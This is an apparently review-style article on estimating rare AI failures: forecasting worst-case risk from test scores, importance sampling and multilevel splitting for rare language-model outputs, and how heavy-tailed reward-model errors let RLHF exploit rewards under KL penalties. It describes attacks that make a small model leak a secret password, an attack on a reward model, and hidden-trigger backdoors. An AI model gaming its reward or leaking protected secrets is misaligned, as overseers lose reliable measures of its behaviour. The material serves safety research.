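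The bias has two causes, both of which flatten the fitted line, so that it reaches 1/n at a higher score. First, on an exponential tail, the highest test score lies on average 0.58/|a| beyond the level that corresponds to its rank, while the tenth-highest lies only 0.05/|a| beyond its own. Second, least squares treats the scores as exact and the ranks as noisy, although the randomness is in the scores.

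A safety forecast is better too high than too low, but a developer can't count on it being too high, because the tail may not be straight. If it isn't, the curvature term and the remainder also affect the forecast error, and they can have either sign. The table shows an idealised line that matches the height and slope of the true log-survival curve at the one-in-1,000 level and is extended to the one-in-100,000 level.

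| Distribution of the score | True one-in-100,000 level | Level on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Standard Gaussian | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.99999 | 1.004 |
| Lognormal | 71 | 52 |
| Power law, ξ = 1/3 | 46 | 25 |

The line is too high for tails lighter than an exponential and too low for the lognormal and the power law. For the uniform distribution, it forecasts a score that cannot occur. The lognormal and the Gaussian both have ξ = 0, so even the right shape parameter does not guarantee a straight line at the levels a test can reach.

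Real scores vary in the same way. Schwarzer and Niekum computed several scores for WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between users and a chatbot, and used 5,000 conversations to forecast each score's maximum over 50,000. The average error ranged from −0.66 to +2.46 across the scores, on a scale where the rank term alone contributes 0.79. The largest overshoot came from a toxicity rating, whose tail behaved as if it had an upper limit just beyond the test data.

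Using more than ten scores makes the forecast less noisy but more biased, as does lowering the threshold of a GPD fit. Estimating ξ instead of assuming it is zero would allow for some curvature but make the forecast noisier.

### When the test set misses a failure mode

The occupancy term concerns something no curve can fix. Suppose a share ε of queries belongs to a separate group that makes the model fail far more often, such as an unusual style of attack. The chance that m test queries include none of them while N future queries include at least one is

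(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N] ≈ e^(−mε) (1 − e^(−Nε))

If 1 in 100,000 queries comes from a different distribution with higher scores, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 test queries include none of these and a million future queries include at least one. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries. A line fitted to those scores may describe the ordinary tail perfectly and still under-predict the worst future score, because that score comes from the other distribution.

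In one example, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a small language model a one-word password, told it to keep the word secret, and measured the probability that various prompts would make it reveal the word. A small share of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. For one password, a line fitted without these attacks forecast a highest score of −0.04, but the actual highest score was 2.6. These scores correspond to risks of 35% and 93%.

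Recalibrating the forecast helps little here. A correction learned from past forecasts can remove an error that is roughly constant or varies with the forecast, but two test sets can give the same forecast when only one of the two sets of future queries contains the missing group, and the correction can't distinguish these cases. A slightly larger test doesn't solve the problem either, because if it is expected to contain about one query from the rare group, the forecast swings depending on whether that query appears. The top ten scores describe the dangerous group only when the test contains many more than ten such queries.

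### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. If the risk of each query is a smooth function of the model's weights, then so is the error of the line. Training can therefore reduce the error directly:

1. Take a pool of queries and split it at random into a small test set and a large future set.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.
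3. Compare the line with the highest scores in the future set, and add up the squared errors with equal weight for each order of magnitude of deployment size.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce this sum, with a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere.
5. Split the pool afresh and repeat.

Without further constraints, this procedure often made models predictable by making them worse. The line tends to forecast too high, so raising the actual risks is an easy way to reduce the forecast error. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block every adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a query's risk. They also redraw the split at each step, because a model trained on a fixed split learned to raise the scores of those particular test queries.

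The password experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and evaluated it on passwords it had not trained on. Each forecast used 44 prompts to predict how likely the worst of 891 was to leak the password. The new method reduced the squared error of this forecast about 60-fold, and the typical miss fell from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Ordinary training to keep the password secret reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. It made the worst leak about as improbable as the new method did, but changed the model's responses to unrelated prompts over a hundred times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

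The gain nearly disappeared in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where the squared error fell only 1.4-fold over three training runs. The untrained 8B model was already more predictable, which partly explains the smaller gain. But its error after training was also much larger than the small model's, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not know why.

A second experiment used a simulated robot that had to cross a grid without touching traps. The new method alone improved the forecast 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training did. Adding a recalibration step raised the improvement to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training with the same step. The experiment used an exact formula for the risk score, which a developer of a larger system would have to replace with noisy estimates.

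The more serious limitation is that the training pool included the rare group. The evaluation used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as training. The method can flatten a bump in the tail that the developer already knows about and can sample from, but these experiments provide no evidence that it would do so for an attack nobody has thought of.

### Sampling failures on purpose

Direct estimation avoids extrapolating a curve. Its main tool is importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution that produces failures often and then corrects for having done so. If x has probability f(x) under normal use and g(x) under the altered distribution, called the proposal, the estimate from N samples is

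(1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] · 1{xᵢ is a failure}

The ratio gives little weight to failures that are much more common under the proposal g than under f. The estimate is correct on average as long as g can produce every failure that f can.

The component in the surrogate example fails when a standard Gaussian load exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. If the proposal is a Gaussian centred on 4.75, half of the draws are failures, and 1,000 draws estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 180 million draws for the same precision.

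Now suppose the component also fails when the load falls below −4.75. The proposal almost never produces such a load, so the estimate doesn't change and is now half the true value, while its apparent standard error is as small as before. A proposal that misses a failure mode therefore causes the same kind of error as a test set that misses one, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

The ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under ordinary sampling. But normalizing this distribution requires dividing by the total probability of failure, which is the quantity being estimated. Practical methods approximate the ideal distribution in different ways.

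### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for comparing methods of estimating the probability that a language model outputs a particular token. It uses three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of random text in which the tokens are independent. The models always output their most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the input.

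Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion), and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The rarest of these tokens occurred only about four times, so their measured probabilities are uncertain by roughly half. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate, so plain sampling would usually find no occurrences.

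Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first calculates which tokens at each position push the model towards the target output, and samples those tokens more often. It treats the positions separately, so it misses cases in which only a combination of tokens produces the target output. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that push the model closer to the target output.

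The other two methods record the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from those, without searching for an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the margin by which the target token loses to the winning token. The other splits each activation vector into a component along one important direction and a remainder, and combines every component with every remainder. If the two parts are independent, 65,000 real samples yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough for one-in-a-billion events to appear.

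The table converts Wu and Hilton's squared errors on the log scale into a typical factor by which each method was wrong.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Gaussian fitted to the margin | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

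Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of four or more. The Gaussian method was hardly better than giving every token the same guess. Recombining activations was limited by its assumption that the two parts were independent. That assumption cannot have held, because even with many more samples the method's accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling.

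Wu and Hilton still consider activation methods worth developing, because importance sampling has to find a failure before it can estimate anything. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger could pose the same difficulty.

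### Importance sampling over a model's responses

The benchmark's models give only one response to each input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents a method for the opposite case, a fixed query with a random response. Its proposal distribution comes from a copy of the same model, whose internal activations the researchers shift to make it more willing to give harmful answers.

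A strongly altered copy fails often but generates responses that the original would almost never produce, so the ratios f/g become tiny for most samples and large for a few. To limit this, the researchers mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or generate only the first few tokens with the copy and the rest with the original. They choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the point at which they switch models using a tenth of the queries, and apply the same settings to all queries.

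The resulting estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers treated the share of harmful answers among 10,000 plain samples as each query's true risk, so the smallest nonzero risk they could record was 1 in 10,000. They also left out queries that produced no harmful answers in those samples. A query with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would therefore enter the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its risk would be recorded as at least ten times too high. The method reports risks as small as 5 in a trillion, but the experiment did not check estimates that small.

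Errors by the judge, a second model that decides whether each response is harmful, also make such rare failures hard to estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a million, an accurate estimate of its flag rate can't fall much below one in a million, even if the model never produces a harmful response.

Small changes in wording also matter more than the precision of any one estimate. Another model rephrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rephrasings were not designed to trick the target model. For Phi-4, the estimated risk of one request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under its most dangerous rephrasing, an increase that a developer would have missed by testing only the original wording.

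The researchers then used the risks of 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. This is much easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and because the rephrasings were split at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

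Multilevel splitting breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Thirty successive events that each have a 50% chance, given the one before, together have a probability of about one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this idea to the activations of Wu and Hilton's models:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, and start with a population of activations.
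2. Score each one by the margin between the target token and its strongest rival. The target wins when the margin is positive.
3. Set a threshold within the current scores, record the share of the population above it, and discard the rest.
4. Replace the discarded activations with copies of the survivors, and move the copies at random in a way that respects the fitted distribution and keeps them above the threshold.
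5. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The fitted distribution must be accurate in its tails, where there is hardly any data. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t for each coordinate. Using Gaussians instead typically made the error measure they were tuning five times as large. The Student-t version still gave estimates that were far too low for some targets, especially for random strings of hexadecimal characters, and they traced those underestimates to a mismatch in the tails of the fitted distribution.

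They took the true probabilities from Wu and Hilton, so their results cover the same range, down to one in a billion. Which method did best depended on how they penalised errors. Wu and Hilton had mainly used a loss that, for a true probability q and an estimate p, equals q/p − log(q/p) − 1. This loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

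Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set the asymmetry:

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

This loss equals the earlier one when ε = 0 and α = 2, and it treats underestimates and overestimates about equally when α = 1.5. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombined activations beat multilevel splitting, because that method tends to overestimate and the loss penalizes overestimates less than underestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer a method that overestimates, but its advantage comes from bias and is little evidence of how well it models the tail.

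### Estimates without any samples

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to remove sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, much as one can sometimes solve an integral with a formula instead of averaging random points.

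The method describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The calculation starts with the known cumulants of the input. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes them according to an exact rule. At each nonlinear step, the method approximates the activation function with polynomials and uses these to estimate the new cumulants. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate answer.

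For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same average squared error, if the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks, which are more common, with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. Sampling needs more draws when an event is rarer, but the computation needed to propagate cumulants does not depend on how often the event occurs.

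Because the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, a developer could in principle train a network to lower its estimated probability of failure without finding a failure. Wu and colleagues have so far trained networks this way only in simple settings, such as imitating another random network. A trained language model is much harder to analyse, because training gives its weights a structure that random weights lack, and no formula describes the queries that users will type.

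## Reward-model errors under optimization

A reward model is a regression model that predicts how good an AI system's output is. To build one for a language model, developers usually show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a network whose scores agree with those choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

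Training a language model against a reward model makes any response that scores too high more likely, so the reward model's errors affect which responses the language model produces. A weather model's errors, by contrast, don't affect rainfall. The reward model's score is U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. Training for high U selects for both high V and high X.

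The simplest way to optimize a score is best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*. A fault confined to that 1% would barely affect the reward model's average accuracy.

### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard is a penalty on how far the trained model π moves from the original model π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

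KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum is over all responses y to a prompt, and the KL divergence is in nats if the logarithms are natural. Best-of-64 selection has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats. Training maximises either the mean of U minus β times the KL divergence, or the mean of U while keeping the divergence within a fixed limit K.

Suppose a response's true value V and its error X are independent standard Gaussians under the original model, so that one response in 740 has an error above 3. With a budget of 10 nats, the model with the highest mean score has an error above 3 in 56% of its responses. Optimization still helps, because it also raises the mean true value by 3.2.

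In practice, further optimization against a reward model can stop helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true reward, as judged by a fixed larger model, first rose like √K and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount this finding in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

### A thousandth of the probability

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error has a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

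Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^(−2) for t above 1, a power law with ξ = 1/2. The original model then makes an error above one million once in a trillion responses. Now raise the probability of all those responses by the same factor until they make up a share ε = 0.001 of the total. If q is their original probability, the KL divergence is approximately

ε log(ε/q) = 0.001 × log(10^(−3)/10^(−12)) ≈ 0.02 nats

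The shift adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the mean reward. The actual increase is about 2,000, because errors above a million average two million in this tail. The other 99.9% of responses keep their relative probabilities, so the model is hardly more useful than before.

The same gain in average reward requires less KL divergence when it comes from larger errors. Moving one response in 100,000 to errors above 100 million again adds at least 1,000, but the divergence is only 0.00024 nats. In general, moving a share ε of responses to errors above t adds at least εt and requires a divergence of at most about ε log(1/S(t)), where S is the survival function of the error. The divergence per unit of reward is therefore at most about log(1/S(t))/t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows if S falls more slowly than any exponential. The table shows the divergence required to move a thousandth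 of the probability above one million for different tails.

| Tail of the error | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Power law, t^(−2) | 0.02 |
| Standard lognormal | 0.09 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1,000 |
| Standard Gaussian | 500 million |

The lognormal has ξ = 0 and is still dangerous here, so a finding that ξ is zero does not make the penalty safe.

With an exponential tail, each extra unit of reward costs about one nat, however far out the errors lie. A cheaper strategy is to raise all the larger errors slightly, but even the best such change gains only 0.21 for 0.02 nats. The proof for a Gaussian is short, and Aouad and colleagues use it to bound true reward. For any function f of the response, the mean of f under the new model is at most K + log E[e^f], where the expectation is under the original model. Setting f to s times the reward's deviation from its original mean gives

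gain ≤ K/s + sσ²/2

The best choice of s makes this bound σ√(2K), which is 0.2σ for K = 0.02. With a heavy-tailed reward, E[e^f] is infinite for every s > 0, so the argument gives no bound.

The Gaussian bound also limits gains in true value. If V is a standard Gaussian under the original model, a model within 0.02 nats of the original can raise the mean of V by at most 0.2, even if it raises mean reward by 1,000.

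### What the theorems assume

The result for heavy tails holds when the original model's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, and the score depends only on the finished response. V and X need not be independent. If V is light-tailed, a model can then have an arbitrarily high mean score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero and its mean true value is arbitrarily close to the original model's.

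Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but training may not find them. In the example, ordinary sampling would almost never produce one of the exploitable responses, so training could reach them only through less extreme ones. They still think a KL cap would probably lead to little or no gain in true value, because once the mean reward is large, making a rare exploit more severe raises reward more than improving ordinary responses does.

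The favourable result assumes that the true value V and the error X are independent. The best model under a KL penalty with coefficient β reweights each response's original probability by e^(U/β), where U = V + X is the learned reward. This weight equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Under independence, the two factors act separately, and e^(V/β) always favours higher true value. When V and X are both Gaussian, larger errors reduce the gain but do not eliminate it. An error with three times the standard deviation of V leaves 32% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give for the same KL budget.

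Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the error is light-tailed and the true value V is light-tailed and unbounded, the mean of V grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This conclusion holds only if the error's tail is lighter than every exponential. If the error is exponential, the penalised objective has no maximum once the penalty weight β is small enough, and the mean of V levels off as the KL budget grows.

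Selecting responses by score produces the same division. In the next table, V is a standard Gaussian and the independent error has mean zero and variance one. The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential.

| Score | Mean true value, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

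Gaussian and Student-t errors are equally harmless at a score of 3, but at 20 Student-t errors make the score almost uninformative, because a huge error is a much more likely explanation than a very good response. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal. They distinguish cases in which further optimization is useless from those in which it does harm.

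### When the error depends on quality

Real errors are probably not independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed with apparently light-tailed reward models. The form of the dependence determines whether it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if true value and error are jointly Gaussian and true value varies more than the error, true value keeps growing even when the two are correlated. They also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for the worst outputs, so that optimization drives true value to its minimum instead of back to its average.

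Gaussian errors can do similar damage if their spread varies with output quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the highest scores then come from outputs at whatever quality level has the noisiest scores. In their simulations, true value ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with a mean of 0. When the noise was greatest for the worst outputs, performance eventually declined in four of six settings with N up to 512, and in the worst case it fell below random choice. In one of those four settings, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

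### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately Gaussian for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. For these, the Hill estimator, which estimates ξ from the logarithms of the largest observations, gave about 0.20 at high thresholds but fluctuated at lower ones.

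A search for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly found a best score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses. Llama's probability of generating that sequence was about e^(−1340). Using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from Llama by 13 nats and the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search found no sequence that could greatly increase the mean reward with little KL divergence, as in the heavy-tailed example.

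The evidence for light tails is limited in several ways:

- The measurements cover scores, not errors. Heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too, but a light-tailed score can still have errors that depend on quality.
- Samples of 16,000 or 30,000 say little about rarer responses. A response that the original model gives once in a trillion times would almost certainly be missing, yet a trained model could give it 1% of the time for about 0.2 nats.
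- The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.
- Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a generalized Pareto distribution nor checked whether their estimates were stable across thresholds, and estimates of ξ are notoriously uncertain.

A model that reads a limited number of tokens has a finite set of possible scores, so its scores have a maximum. A heavy tail can still matter in practice if the scores follow it up to a high enough level.

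### Newer measurements

Later work also points to light tails under ordinary sampling. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) used a small Llama model to complete partial answers to competition mathematics problems and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. In two detailed examples with 5,000 completions each, the top 20% of scores closely matched the tail of a Gaussian. Nine further examples looked similar. But most of that top 20% is not very extreme, and these too are reward scores rather than reward-model errors.

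*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that the tails varied widely. The paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. In the terms used here, all its estimates correspond to a negative ξ, so they are not evidence of power laws.

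Optimization can find scores that sampling does not, so a tail measured before training may not describe the scores that training reaches. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 by feeding token codes directly into it, without the prompt. Such attacks can earn very high scores with nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became visibly heavier than a Gaussian's, although the attacker had unusual access to the reward model.

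Gui and colleagues measured whether the highest-scoring responses were good, rather than estimating ξ. They used tasks with checkable answers, 13 learned reward models and 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of responses by score was correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were on one code-generation benchmark. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of the highest-scoring of two lowered the success rate by 5.9 percentage points. The spread of the scores' upper tail poorly predicted which combinations would fail, whereas ordinary ranking accuracy predicted failures about as well as the correctness of the top eighth did.

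### Rényi penalties

A different penalty can make rare exploits expensive even when the tail is heavy. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(π, π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π₀(y) (π(y)/π₀(y))^α

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the power-law example, training made the exploitable responses a billion times more likely. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of that ratio and multiplies it by 0.001, while the Rényi divergence raises the ratio to a power before averaging. For the same change, the Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats at order 2 and 17.3 at order 3, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02.

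The choice of penalty also changes how the best model reweights responses. Under a KL penalty, it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Zhang and colleagues show that under a Rényi constraint of order α, the factor is zero for scores U below some threshold t and proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) above it, so at order 2 it grows only linearly above the threshold.

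Their guarantee covers scores whose deviations from the mean exceed t with probability at most 2e^(−(t/c)^θ), for some scale c and exponent θ > 0. The tail is light when θ is at least 1 and can be heavy when θ is smaller. For any trained model,

gain in mean score ≤ c · [2^(1/θ) · (D_α + B)^(1/θ) + 2]

where B depends only on α and θ. A fixed Rényi budget therefore rules out unlimited growth in the score. But the bound is loose, since it allows a gain of more than 2c even when the model has not changed. It also applies only to the reward model's score and does not guarantee any improvement in true value.

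The tail assumption excludes lognormal and power-law scores, including the worked example. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the mean of a product, covers power laws. For a fixed Rényi budget of order α, it limits the mean score if the score's moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite, which requires α > 1/(1 − ξ). With ξ = 1/2, α must be above 2. At α = 3, a budget of 0.02 nats limits the gain in the example to less than 0.6, compared with about 2,000 under the KL penalty. Choosing a safe α therefore requires an upper limit on ξ.

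Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, and used a stronger reward model's scores as a proxy for true value. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores rose and mostly levelled off. The attack on Skywork gave a similar contrast at orders 2 and 4. All runs used the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty.

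Earlier work supports the order-2 case. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that the chi-squared divergence, unlike KL, measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new model's responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested both penalties in five environments and found that chi-squared penalties often prevented exploitation of reward errors better than KL penalties did.

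Developers can also change the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes further training that makes a reward model score unfamiliar responses cautiously. With this reward model, the language model did better without a KL penalty than with one. Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a loss far beyond the cap.
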